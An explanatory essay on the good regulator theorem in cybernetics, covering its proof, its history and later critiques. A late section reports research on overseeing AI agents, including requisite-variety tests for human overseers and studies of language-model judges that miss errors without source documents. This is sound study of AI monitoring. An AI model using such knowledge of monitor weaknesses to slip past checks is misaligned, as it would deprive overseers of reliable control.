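# The Good Regulator Theorem and Whether Steering a System Requires a Model of It

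## Regulators, disturbances and kinds of model

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that a regulator that is as effective and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. The theorem raises the question of whether a thermostat must contain a model of the room, a pilot a model of the aircraft, or a central bank a model of the economy.

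Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist by training who had helped found cybernetics. By 1970 engineers and scientists were already building models of air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banking centres. They built them because a model might help, so a sceptical sponsor could always object that modelling was a waste of time. Conant and Ashby wanted to settle the matter with a proof, from which they thought neurologists could also learn something definite about what a brain has to do.

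### The parts of a regulated system

A household thermostat can illustrate every part of the argument. Suppose that any temperature between 19 and 25 °C is acceptable, the range used in the thermostat example in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The thermostat switches the heating on when the air falls below 20 °C and off when it rises above 22 °C.

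A regulator chooses actions to keep some outcome within bounds or near a goal. Here the regulator is the thermostat, and the outcome is the room's temperature. The regulated system is the room, including its walls, windows and air. The room's state and whether the heating is on together produce the temperature a few minutes later. A disturbance is a change from outside, such as a frosty night, an open door or the arrival of twenty guests, that would push the outcome away from the goal if the regulator did nothing. The thermostat's policy is the rule "on below 20, off above 22, otherwise no change". A policy can also involve chance, such as tossing a coin to choose between two responses.

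In Conant and Ashby's airport example, the regulator is the control tower, the regulated system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and the disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies.

Ashby's earlier textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describes a test of how good a regulator is. A buyer choosing between two thermostatic water-baths exposes both to similar disturbances for a day, then compares their temperature records. The buyer cannot tell from the better bath's record what disturbances it underwent. Similarly, a good pilot's passengers cannot tell whether it is gusty outside.

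### Acting on the error and acting on the cause

The thermostat responds to the open door only after the air has cooled. This is error-controlled regulation, or feedback, in which the regulator acts on a deviation after it appears. A heating system with a sensor on the outside wall, which fires the boiler as the night turns cold and before the room does, uses cause-controlled regulation, or feedforward. A cow uses both kinds of regulation. Conant and Ashby describe a temperature recorder in the brain of a cow standing in a blast of icy air. Its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have registered the cold and the body has started to make heat. A slower mechanism, which responds only once the blood cools, is held in reserve.

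In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argued that feedback cannot regulate perfectly. A thermostat detects disturbances only through their effect on the temperature, so if it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would have nothing to respond to. It needs small errors to get the information it uses to prevent large ones. Conant and Ashby went further and called this kind of regulation, error control, "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

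Many control engineers would not accept that as practical advice. Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, simulated a process in which the control action was supposed to have as much effect as the disturbance. A feedforward controller measured the disturbance, applied an equal and opposite action, and cancelled it completely. Skogestad then changed the process without adjusting the controller. When the process responded half as strongly as expected, feedforward removed only half of the disturbance. When it responded twice as strongly, feedforward overshot, leaving an error as large as with no control but in the opposite direction. A feedback controller on the same process was hardly affected by either change. However, feedback is sensitive to delay. A loop tuned to respond in about one second coped with an extra delay of one second, began to oscillate at two and became unstable at three, while feedforward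 was little affected.

Error control is inferior if the alternative is a regulator that can observe the disturbance and accurately predict the effects of both the disturbance and the response. Those abilities are already a good part of what people mean by having a model. Feedback, in Skogestad's words, needs "only a very crude model". *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of university lecture slides, likewise teaches that feedback does not require a mathematical model of the process, though one can be very useful in designing the controller. The model may therefore be in the engineer's head or notebook rather than in the device.

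A central bank uses feedback when it raises interest rates because inflation has gone above target, and feedforward when it raises them because its forecasters expect more expensive oil to push up other prices. Skogestad lists running a central bank among the possible applications of a method that relies on feedback. The method is to find one quantity that, if held steady, keeps the whole operation close to its best. For a marathon runner this is probably heart rate, and a runner who holds it steady doesn't need a computer model of the course. But Skogestad's systematic rule for choosing the quantity does need a model, which may come from experiment.

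### Entropy and mutual information

Two measures from information theory run through the whole subject. The first is entropy, which expresses in bits how spread out a variable's possible values are. If the values have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

With four equally likely outcomes, each term contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, so the total is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which one occurred. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. Uneven probabilities give a value in between. For example, ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ give 1¾ bits.

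Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy is useful because it also applies to outcomes that can be sorted into categories but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl. However, it does not show whether the outcome is a good one, since the temperature of a room stuck at 5 °C also has an entropy of 0. In his textbook, Ashby had required a thermostat to keep the temperature in a range that was both narrow and right, but entropy reflects only the narrowness.

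Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of the first variable minus whatever uncertainty about it remains once one knows the second:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose the weather has four equally likely states. An outdoor sensor that always reports the correct state carries 2 − 0 = 2 bits of information about the weather. A broken sensor that always gives the same reading carries 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

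An imperfect sensor can lose more information than its error rate suggests. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* repeats an example from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a line carries 0s and 1s equally often and one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong. The remaining uncertainty about each symbol sent is 0.081 bits, so the mutual information is 1.000 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per symbol. The loss is about eight per cent rather than one because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If someone cut the line and the receiver tossed a coin for every symbol, half the symbols would still be right, but the mutual information would be zero.

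### Requisite variety

Fourteen years before the theorem, Ashby stated a law about regulators that people often confuse with it. He introduced it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as a game. The disturbance picks a row of the table below. The regulator sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator's goal is an *a*.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
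|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three columns available, the regulator always wins by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can still get an *a* against rows 1 and 2, but row 3 yields *c* or *b*, so at least two different outcomes will occur. With only α, all three outcomes occur.

The general rule covers any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If there are r disturbances and c responses, the regulator cannot bring the number of different outcomes below r/c. With variety measured in bits, division becomes subtraction:

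variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

If a regulator has four possible responses (2 bits) to sixteen possible disturbances (4 bits), at least four outcomes (2 bits) remain possible. This illustrates Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". The limit follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table of disturbances and responses, so no invention can avoid it.

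Under the condition on the columns, a regulator that never changed its response would let every difference among the disturbances through to the outcome. Real surroundings often absorb some of those differences, as when thick walls even out the weather before any thermostat acts. Ashby's extended version of the law accounts for this by subtracting a further term, which is log k if each outcome appears k times in a column. Responses can also build up variety over time. A thermostat has just two responses at any moment, but if it can switch once a minute, it has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of responses in an hour.

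The law concerns the number of responses and does not require them to resemble anything. A press photographer with twenty subjects at different distances and in different light needs a camera with at least twenty settings, but a setting does not look like a subject. The 1970 claim adds a requirement of resemblance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, an online reference entry credited to the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, therefore calls it a stronger version of requisite variety, in which the regulator must have enough responses and also be or have a representation of the system that preserves its structure. The game suggests a possible route from the law to the 1970 claim, because the regulator wins only by tying each response to a particular disturbance, and that pairing is at least a weak correspondence.

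### Where the 1970 paper came from

The scheme of disturbance, response and outcome has a precursor in biology. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff described purposeful behaviour in terms of a variable that affects both an organism's response and its circumstances, which then jointly determine a later event. Ashby matched each of these terms with one of his own in 1956, and he and Conant still built on Sommerhoff's scheme in 1970. Their work belonged to cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener had named in 1948. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, regards present-day research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics. The theorem's immediate source was Conant's 1969 paper, *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, which tied regulation to the mutual information between the regulator and the system it works against, and distinguished error-controlled from cause-controlled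 regulators. That result led Conant and Ashby to think that modelling might be a necessary part of regulating.

### Four things people call a model

Conant and Ashby found "regulation" fairly easy to define, but they admit that "model" was harder. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which anyone would call a model, and move by small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, an aerial photograph, a Mercator projection and a subway map that gets only the connections right. They find no point in this series where the examples stop being models. Mathematical definitions of sameness of structure are just as plentiful, and they concede that an author could make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definition. Writers on their theorem use "model" in at least four senses.

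The weakest kind of model is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions. Conant and Ashby use "model" in this sense in their theorem. A thermostat qualifies because it maps a cold room to "on" and a warm room to "off". A thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room when the room is hot, also qualifies.

A structure-preserving copy is a much more demanding kind of model. It requires a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves a system's structure but may merge several of its states into one. A homomorphism that merges no states is an isomorphism. If the system changes over time, letting it run for a step and then translating its new state into the copy's terms must give the same result as translating first and then letting the copy run for a step. In Conant and Ashby's example, an electric current in conducting sheets reproduces, in real time, the flow of groundwater in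 Arizona. A simple thermostat contains no such copy, because if it were taken off the wall, no part of it would go on cooling as the room would.

In a third sense, probably the everyday one, a model predicts what actions will do. A central bank's economists have such a model if they can predict next year's inflation both with and without a rate rise. AI researchers usually mean something similar by a "world model", though they too disagree about how strict the definition should be. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats a full causal model as a very strong requirement and looks for a definition that also admits weaker ones. It uses the 1970 paper's idea of isomorphism as a point of reference, but judges the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. The thermostat has no model in this third sense either, since nothing in it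 represents how warm the room will be in ten minutes if the heating stays on.

Under the last meaning, the observer supplies part of the model. For Virgo and colleagues, a regulator has a model if an observer can assign beliefs about the surroundings to each of its internal states, so that the beliefs change with incoming signals as a consistent reasoner's would. A different observer might assign different beliefs to the same device. Even a doorstop has a model by this definition, though a trivial one, because the belief assigned to it never changes.

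Much of the dispute over the theorem depends on which of these kinds of model a writer means, and writers use "must" with all of them. In Conant and Ashby's title, the regulator must *be* a model, whereas later writers often say that it must *contain* one, which adds to the confusion. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense" but denies that this makes it conscious. The concession is trivial if the relevant sense is a mapping, but false of an ordinary thermostat if it is a predictor. Similarly, a proof that every good pilot's actions must depend in a regular way on what the aircraft is doing would not show that the pilot can foresee what the aircraft will do next.

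## Conant and Ashby's case that a model is compulsory

To prove that a good regulator must be a model, Conant and Ashby first had to define regulation without mentioning models. They based their definition on Sommerhoff's scheme, which they thought had withstood twenty years of scrutiny, and illustrated it with a hunter firing at a pheasant.

### Five sets of events

| Set | What it contains | In the pheasant shoot |
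|---|---|---|
| D | Disturbances | The bird's angle of approach, the hunter's posture, the wind, the light |
| S | Events in the regulated system | The motion of the bird and the gun |
| R | Events in the regulator | Activity in the hunter's brain |
| Z | All possible outcomes | Hits and misses |
| G | The good outcomes within Z | Hits |

A disturbance d affects both how the bird and the gun move, which is the system event φ(d), and what happens in the hunter's brain, which is the regulator event ρ(d). A third mapping, ψ, turns that pair of events into an outcome. The hunter is a good regulator if ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every d in D, meaning that the shot hits the bird whatever the angle, wind and light.

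This definition is very general. The relationships need not be linear or continuous, the events need not lie on any scale of measurement, and the regulator can have memory, as long as the sets include earlier events. The definition also makes the idea of a model seem natural, because the hunter's brain has no influence over the bird's flight, but its activity has to correspond to that flight closely enough for the shot to hit.

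The definition is all or nothing, since a single miss disqualifies the hunter. Conant and Ashby considered two graded measures of success, the root-mean-square size of the outcomes on a numerical scale and the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). The two tend to agree where both apply, although a mathematician can construct cases in which they differ. Conant and Ashby chose entropy, and the set G plays no part in the rest of the argument. A hunter who misses every time in the same way has an outcome entropy of 0, like the room stuck at 5 °C.

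Conant and Ashby also used entropy to argue that error control is "inferior". Feedback needs some error to work with, so it cannot reduce H(Z) to zero, whereas a regulator that observes the cause directly, as the cow does through its skin, is not limited in this way. They meant that error control has a worse best possible result, which leaves open how any two actual devices would compare. They believed that the higher organisms had evolved progressively towards cause control. They had cause control in mind for the rest of the paper, though they thought much of it also applied to error control.

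### The theorem

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes H(Z). Their theorem is that a mapping h: S → R relates a system's events to those of its simplest optimal regulator. Whenever the system is in state s, this regulator takes one particular action, h(s).

They count such a regulator as a model because of the definition of "model" they settled on, after reviewing several candidates from group theory and the theory of machines. It treats the system and the regulator as two boxes that receive the same input i. If the system responds with σ(i) and the regulator with ρ(i), the regulator is a model of the system when some mapping h satisfies

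ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every i.

The regulator's actions are then "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". Someone who knew h could work out which shot the hunter had chosen from a film showing only the pheasant.

### The proof, with four flights and three shots

A small version of the pheasant shoot is enough to follow the whole proof. Suppose the bird flies in one of four ways, s1 to s4, each equally likely, and the hunter has three kinds of shot, r1 to r3. The letters x, y and w stand for missing behind, above and below the bird.

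| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | good | good | x | y |
| r2 | x | y | good | good |
| r3 | good | x | y | w |

Conant and Ashby hold fixed the table of outcomes, ψ, and the probabilities of the system's states, p(S). Regulators therefore differ only in their policy, p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy and p(S) together determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore H(Z).

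A hunter who always uses r1 hits half the time and gets x and y a quarter of the time each, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Always using r2 also gives 1.5 bits. Always using r3 produces four different outcomes equally often, so the entropy is 2 bits. But a hunter who answers s1 and s2 with r1, and s3 and s4 with r2, hits every time, so the entropy is 0.

Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes. That is true here, because "good" is the only outcome the hunter can get on all four flights. If r3 gave x in s4 instead of w, the hunter could also shoot behind the bird every time, and this policy would tie for the lowest entropy. Conant and Ashby exclude such ties, saying they would complicate the proof without changing anything essential. This seems right, because the rest of the argument examines one optimal policy at a time.

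The main step is a lemma: if an optimal regulator uses more than one action in a given state, all of those actions must lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby prove it by contradiction. Suppose the hunter follows the perfect policy except in s3, where a coin toss decides between r1, which misses behind, and r2, which hits. The outcomes are then "good" with probability 7/8 and x with probability 1/8, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. The hunter can do better by moving some probability Δ from the less common outcome to the more common one, which means using r2 more often in s3. If p₁ is the larger of the two probabilities and p₂ the smaller, the entropy changes at the rate

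dH/dΔ = log₂[(p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)].

The fraction is less than 1 for any positive Δ, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. The entropy reaches 0 when the hunter always uses r2 in s3. Shifting probability toward r1 instead would have raised the entropy, to 0.81 bits if the hunter always used r1.

Any regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can make the same adjustment. It can always lower H(Z) by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall, or either one if they are equally common. An optimal regulator cannot lower H(Z) any further, so it never mixes such actions, which proves the lemma.

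The lemma still allows some randomness. In s1, both r1 and r3 hit the bird, so a hunter could toss a coin to choose between them and keep the entropy at 0. In the last step of the proof, Conant and Ashby remove this randomness by picking any one of the actions in use for each state, giving it probability 1 and the others probability 0. The outcomes do not change, and because each state now has only one action, the policy is a mapping from S to R. They call this the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense".

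"Simplest" here means only that no chance is involved. A hunter who always answers s1 with r3 also counts as simplest, despite using three kinds of shot when two would be enough. The mapping can also merge states. In the two-shot policy, h maps s1 and s2 to one shot and s3 and s4 to the other, so the shots reveal only 1 of the 2 bits of information about the bird's flight. The paper's abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which would rule out merging, but the theorem allows it.

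### What Conant and Ashby added to the theorem

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the coin-tossing hunter is as successful as the one who follows h. An optimal regulator can therefore fail to be a model in their sense, but only if it is "unnecessarily complex". Their title's claim about "every" good regulator is true only if such regulators are excluded.

They also see a practical benefit, which is that anyone looking for the best regulator needs to search only the mappings from S to R. Four flights and three shots allow 3⁴ = 81 mappings, whereas infinitely many policies involve chance. Exactly two of the 81 mappings bring the entropy to 0.

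Conant and Ashby never mention the regulator's inputs in the proof, so they conclude that it applies both to a regulator that learns of a disturbance through the system and to one that receives the disturbance directly. In the first case, the regulator's events are mapped versions of the system's events. They consider the modelling stronger in the second case, the hunter's, because the regulator has the same input as the system and a corresponding output, so it must be a homomorphism or isomorphism of the system. However, writing the policy as p(R|S) lets each action depend on the exact state. A hunter who cannot tell s2 from s3 cannot follow h, and the proof does not cover what such a hunter should do.

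The proof requires p(S) to be constant, but Conant and Ashby note that if the probabilities drift slowly, it still holds over any period in which they are nearly constant. The best mapping may then drift too, so regulating a changing system can require a changing model.

The pheasant shoot can illustrate this if the hunter can no longer use r2, which puts perfect regulation out of reach. When the four flights are equally common, the best policy is r3 in s3 and r1 otherwise. Half the shots hit and half go above the bird, which leaves 1 bit of entropy in the outcome. Now suppose the birds' habits change, so that s2 and s3 make up 45 per cent of flights each, and s1 and s4 make up 5 per cent each. The old policy still leaves 1 bit. Switching to r3 in s2 and r1 in s3 sends nine shots in ten behind the bird and leaves 0.57 bits. By the entropy measure the hunter has improved, although the hit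 rate has fallen from one in two to one in twenty.

### Conclusions for designers and for the brain

Conant and Ashby thought the theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". A designer could now cite a proof to a sceptical sponsor, and could start work on any new regulator by reasoning, "A model will be needed; let's build one."

This advice goes further than the theorem, which is about the finished regulator, not how anyone arrives at it. Conant and Ashby say that the model may have developed unintentionally as the regulator improved. A hunter who tried different shots until the misses stopped would end up following h, and would satisfy the theorem as fully as one who had started with a diagram of the four flights.

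Conant and Ashby end their paper with their boldest conclusion, that the brain "must" model its environment and that this is no longer in question. Other scientists had often suggested that it does, but as far as Conant and Ashby knew, only as a possibility. They compared the brain with the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that the heart must be doing its job correctly, whatever it did. Hydraulic engineers had since learned enough about pumping to know what a heart ought to do and to measure how efficiently it does it. Conant and Ashby argued that the theory of regulation would supply a similar standard for the brain and so establish a "theoretical neurology".

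Conant and Ashby state their conclusion more carefully in the abstract than in the paper's last sentence. In the abstract, the brain must model its environment *so far as* it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival. They give no evidence that actual brains reach the minimum entropy or avoid all unnecessary randomness. They might have replied, as the heart comparison suggests, that the theorem describes what an ideal regulator does, and that physiologists can then measure how far a real brain falls short. But on that reading, the theorem is a standard for judging brains and cannot by itself establish what any brain contains. Conant and Ashby also claim in the abstract that the brain must form its models "in learning", but learning appears nowhere in the proof.

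### How later writers have used it

Conant and Ashby's paper became a landmark. The collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* pairs it with a modern commentary by Crutchfield, who re-examines it using nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. Crutchfield sees a need to understand complex systems well enough to design them, but thinks the main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction, understanding and design are inherently difficult, with chaos as one example. If regulation requires a model, as Conant and Ashby held, then regulating such systems must be difficult too.

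Some cognitive scientists took up Conant and Ashby's claim about the brain. Virgo and colleagues say it influenced some work on the free energy principle, a theory in which organisms persist by keeping their sensations unsurprising. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), a paper in that tradition, argues that any system that acts to minimize entropy in this way must have a model of the regularities it expects to meet. Over its lifetime and its species' evolution, an organism would therefore become a model of its environment, which the paper presents as entirely consistent with the theorem. Both arguments start from the minimization of entropy, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had started from different premises.

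*TEVSER* (2026), a theory of how living and artificial systems represent themselves, relies more heavily on the theorem. It starts from the premise that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and defines an organism's self-representation as the set of all the models its regulators contain. If the theorem guarantees only a mapping from states to actions, that premise needs other support.

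Writers on AI often cite the 1970 paper as the origin of the world model. *Business World Model* (2026) treats the 1970 paper's title as a neat summary of the idea's roots in control theory, and draws the lesson that good control needs an internal predictive model, though not an exact copy of the system. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) calls the theorem the "classical statement" of what a competent agent must have learned about its environment. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) recasts the theorem as a tool for designing AI systems and describes good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system. The hunter's best policy is a counterexample to that description, because it uses the same shot for two different flights.

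Prediction does not appear in the 1970 theorem either. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) calls the theorem influential but notes criticism that its definitions are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish the main claim.

The title also appears in the debate about how people can oversee AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the theorem in its argument that control theory applies directly even to superintelligent systems, on the ground that engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a separate regulator. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing companies' AI agents, likewise cite as established that every good regulator "must contain a model" of its system. However, their test of human oversight comes from requisite variety and does not depend on the 1970 theorem. It requires that the variety of the human overseers' responses,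 multiplied by whatever amplification their tools provide, at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses the theorem more cautiously. Janssen holds that it applies only to a supervisor that senses what an AI agent is doing, makes decisions and can affect what happens next. An auditor who only reviews the records afterwards is not a regulator in this sense. The theorem also doesn't specify what a supervisor's model should contain, so Janssen argues for that separately. In one example, an AI agent reads confidential information about a deal while another sends messages to a trading desk, and each action is permitted. To find out whether confidential information reached the traders, the supervisor needs a record that links what the first agent read to what the second sent.

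Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tried to base experiments on the theory. They studied AI judges, which are language models that check other language models' output, and treated a judge as a regulator whenever a system acts on its reports. They note that the theorem is more specific than its title suggests, and derive from it the modest requirement that a judge may treat two situations as the same only if they call for the same verdict on every possible answer.

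In one of their examples, an AI assistant was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

The pattern held on a larger benchmark, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of up to 17, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Bad feedback could also do harm. In a test of following instructions, an AI system's initial answers met 84 per cent of the requirements. The figure fell to 70 per cent when the system revised them using reports from a judge that could not see the instructions, and rose to 87 per cent when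 it was told to revise without a report.

Kumar and colleagues classify the judge without sources as an error-controlled regulator, but it is often worse off than one. A thermostat can read the temperature it is trying to correct, whereas this judge often cannot detect the error, because the error is a mismatch with a document it has not seen. The experiments are good evidence that an overseer needs the relevant information, but they do not test whether an overseer that has the information must also contain a model. The theory also predicted results poorly. Of 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance and then tested, 50 went in the expected direction but only 32 met the standard they had set, and most of the quantitative predictions derived from the theory failed. Kumar and colleagues therefore base their advice to designers on their measurements rather than on Ashby's framework.

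## The objection that the proof shows much less than the title

Several readers of Conant and Ashby's paper have found a gap between its title and its proof. In 2016 the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote on his blog, Azimuth, that he had got stuck on the paper because it used basic notation in unusual ways and he could not find a clear statement of the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He offered a guess at the theorem's core. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper had perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

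Conant and Ashby's formula for good regulation, ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ, puzzles readers, but understanding it doesn't help with the proof because the theorem uses entropy instead. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez, interprets the formula as requiring the regulator's moves to be among those that win against the disturbance. In the pheasant shoot, that means r1 or r3 against s1, r1 against s2, and r2 against s3 and s4. Wentworth accepts the proof's central lemma but, like most later critics, objects that it has little to do with models.

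### A mapping can be constant

Suppose the hunter in the four-flight example buys a better gun, so that r1 now hits the bird however it flies.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | good | good | good | good |
| r2 | x | y | good | good |
| r3 | good | x | y | w |

The hunter can fire r1 every time without looking at the pheasant. The entropy of the outcome is then 0, so no policy can do better. "Always r1" is a mapping from flights to shots, so by Conant and Ashby's definition this hunter is a model of the pheasant, even though the shots carry no information about how it flew.

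Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) briefly make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*. They point out that the policy the theorem treats as a model could assign the same action to every state. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of where the hole is, but it isn't a model of anything.

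The theorem does not even single out the constant policy. With the new gun, eight of the 81 mappings bring the entropy to 0, and all eight count as "simplest" because none involves chance. One of them assigns r3, r1, r2 and r2 to the four flights, so its response carries 1.5 bits of information about the flight, while the constant policy's response carries none. Two optimal regulators of the same system can therefore differ in how much information they carry about it.

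Wentworth gives a counterexample at the other extreme, a regulator that is just the identity function and returns the system's state unchanged. Its output matches the system perfectly, so it meets even the abstract's requirement that a regulator be "isomorphic" with the system, though a piece of wire could do the same job.

Ashby's earlier law suggests the best reply to the constant regulator. That law applies to games in which no single response gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. In such a game, a hunter who wants the same result every time must use a different shot for every flight, so perfect regulation requires a one-to-one mapping. The new gun doesn't meet that condition, because r1 gives "good" four times. So how closely a good regulator must follow its system depends on how much of the disturbance the surroundings absorb, and the 1970 theorem sets no minimum.

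Even a one-to-one mapping need not predict anything. Thobani considers this the main shortcoming, arguing that a model must make predictions about the target system that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. Some of the scientists who cite the theorem need models that do this. Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada cited it in 2013 as proof that the brain needs internal models, and by Thobani's account they meant representations that can simulate possible futures.

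### A regulator that already sees the state

The policy in the proof, p(R|S), responds to the system's exact state. Wentworth objects that this is a different and easier problem than the one Conant and Ashby introduce, in which the regulator has to act on whatever it learns about the disturbance. He also objects that they switch problems without telling the reader. A regulator that receives the state as its input has nothing to infer, so it is unsurprising that its action is a function of the state.

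Wentworth's first repair is to give the regulator some other input, X, from which it could in principle work out the state. The hunter now sees a whole scene, with clouds and hedges as well as a bird. Conant and Ashby's argument still holds, and the simplest optimal shot depends only on the bird's flight. Wentworth thinks this is probably what they intended. But it doesn't show that the hunter works out the flight, because a hunter who had memorized the right shot for every possible scene would behave identically.

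The next repair deals with inputs that leave the state uncertain. Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, where u is the value of an outcome. After an observation x, the regulator should choose the action r that maximizes

Σₛ P(s|x) u(ψ(r,s)).

The observation enters this sum only through the posterior distribution P(s|x), the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed. Two observations with the same posterior therefore give the regulator the same problem.

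Suppose the hunter has the old gun, counts a hit as 1 and a miss as 0, and is shooting in mist. A glimpse of the bird leaves a 70 per cent chance of s2 and a 30 per cent chance of s3. Shot r1 then hits with probability 0.7, r2 with probability 0.3, and r3 never, so the hunter should use r1. If a rustle of wings on another day leaves the same odds, the hunter should use r1 again. If the glimpse and the rustle both left even odds, r1 and r2 would tie, and the hunter could use r1 after the glimpse and r2 after the rustle without lowering the chance of a hit. Wentworth rules this out as needless variation, in the spirit of Conant and Ashby's "unnecessarily complex". The regulator's action then depends on its observations only through the posterior.

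This claim is more interesting than the original because it ties the action to what the evidence implies about the system. It is still a claim about behaviour, since nobody has to calculate the posterior. The action may also reveal little about the posterior. The hunter fires r1 whether the odds are 70 to 30 or 90 to 10. Wentworth also proves a separate theorem about when a regulator must store the whole posterior, which assumes that the regulator has to prepare for many possible goals.

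Wentworth was not sure that the repaired result would hold for entropy. A regulator that maximizes expected utility can treat each observation separately, but one that minimizes entropy has to consider them together. For example, if a hunter always shoots behind the target in mist and above it in sunshine, the entropy of the misses is 0 in each kind of weather but 1 bit over a year with equal amounts of both.

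Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, showed that this difficulty is not fatal. Harwood lets the regulator see only part of its environment, and lets chance affect both the system's state and the outcome. Suppose that on one observation the regulator chooses action a with probability q and action b otherwise, while its policy for all other observations stays fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always chose a on that observation, and B the distribution if it always chose b. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts:

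H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

The right-hand side cannot be lower than the smaller of H(A) and H(B), so always choosing the action with the lower entropy is at least as good as mixing the two, and strictly better if A and B differ. For example, if A gives two outcomes probabilities of ¾ and ¼, and B gives them ¼ and ¾, each has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but an equal mixture has 1 bit. An optimal regulator therefore randomizes only between actions that lead to the same distribution of outcomes, and the simplicity condition removes this randomness.

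The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior. Responding to them differently is equivalent to receiving one observation and then tossing a weighted coin, which cannot help. So the simplest entropy-minimizing regulator also acts on the posterior alone. Harwood's proof does not need Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes.

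Harwood calls the result "behavioural" and not "structural" because it restricts how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs but implies nothing about the mechanism that connects them. The result also still allows a constant policy, so it answers the objection about perfect information but not the previous one.

### Success without simplicity

The example of the coin-tossing hunter showed that success alone does not produce the mapping, which comes from the demand for simplicity. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the theorem establishes only that some good regulators are models, and they credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing the problem earlier.

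Conant and Ashby conceded this themselves, so they have to argue that nobody would want the extra complexity. Thobani doubts even that, because a regulator without randomness may not be the simplest to build. If a hunter's hand naturally wavers between two shots that both hit, training it not to waver would take effort and wouldn't bring down more birds.

Two points support Conant and Ashby. First, their lemma does not require the regulator to be simple. Any optimal regulator in their setting, even one that varies its response to the same state, produces exactly one outcome for each state. Second, a commenter on Wentworth's post describes a variant in which only some features of the regulator and the system can affect the outcome. The mapping then has to hold only between those features, so the regulator can be noisy in ways that don't affect the outcome. Neither point shows that every good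 regulator must be a model, as the title claims. Richens and colleagues also do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

Another commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city where rubbish tends to pile up. A regulator that tries to clean the streets succeeds on some days and fails on others, while one that does nothing leaves them full of rubbish every day. Doing nothing gives the lower entropy, so it is the better regulation by Conant and Ashby's measure.

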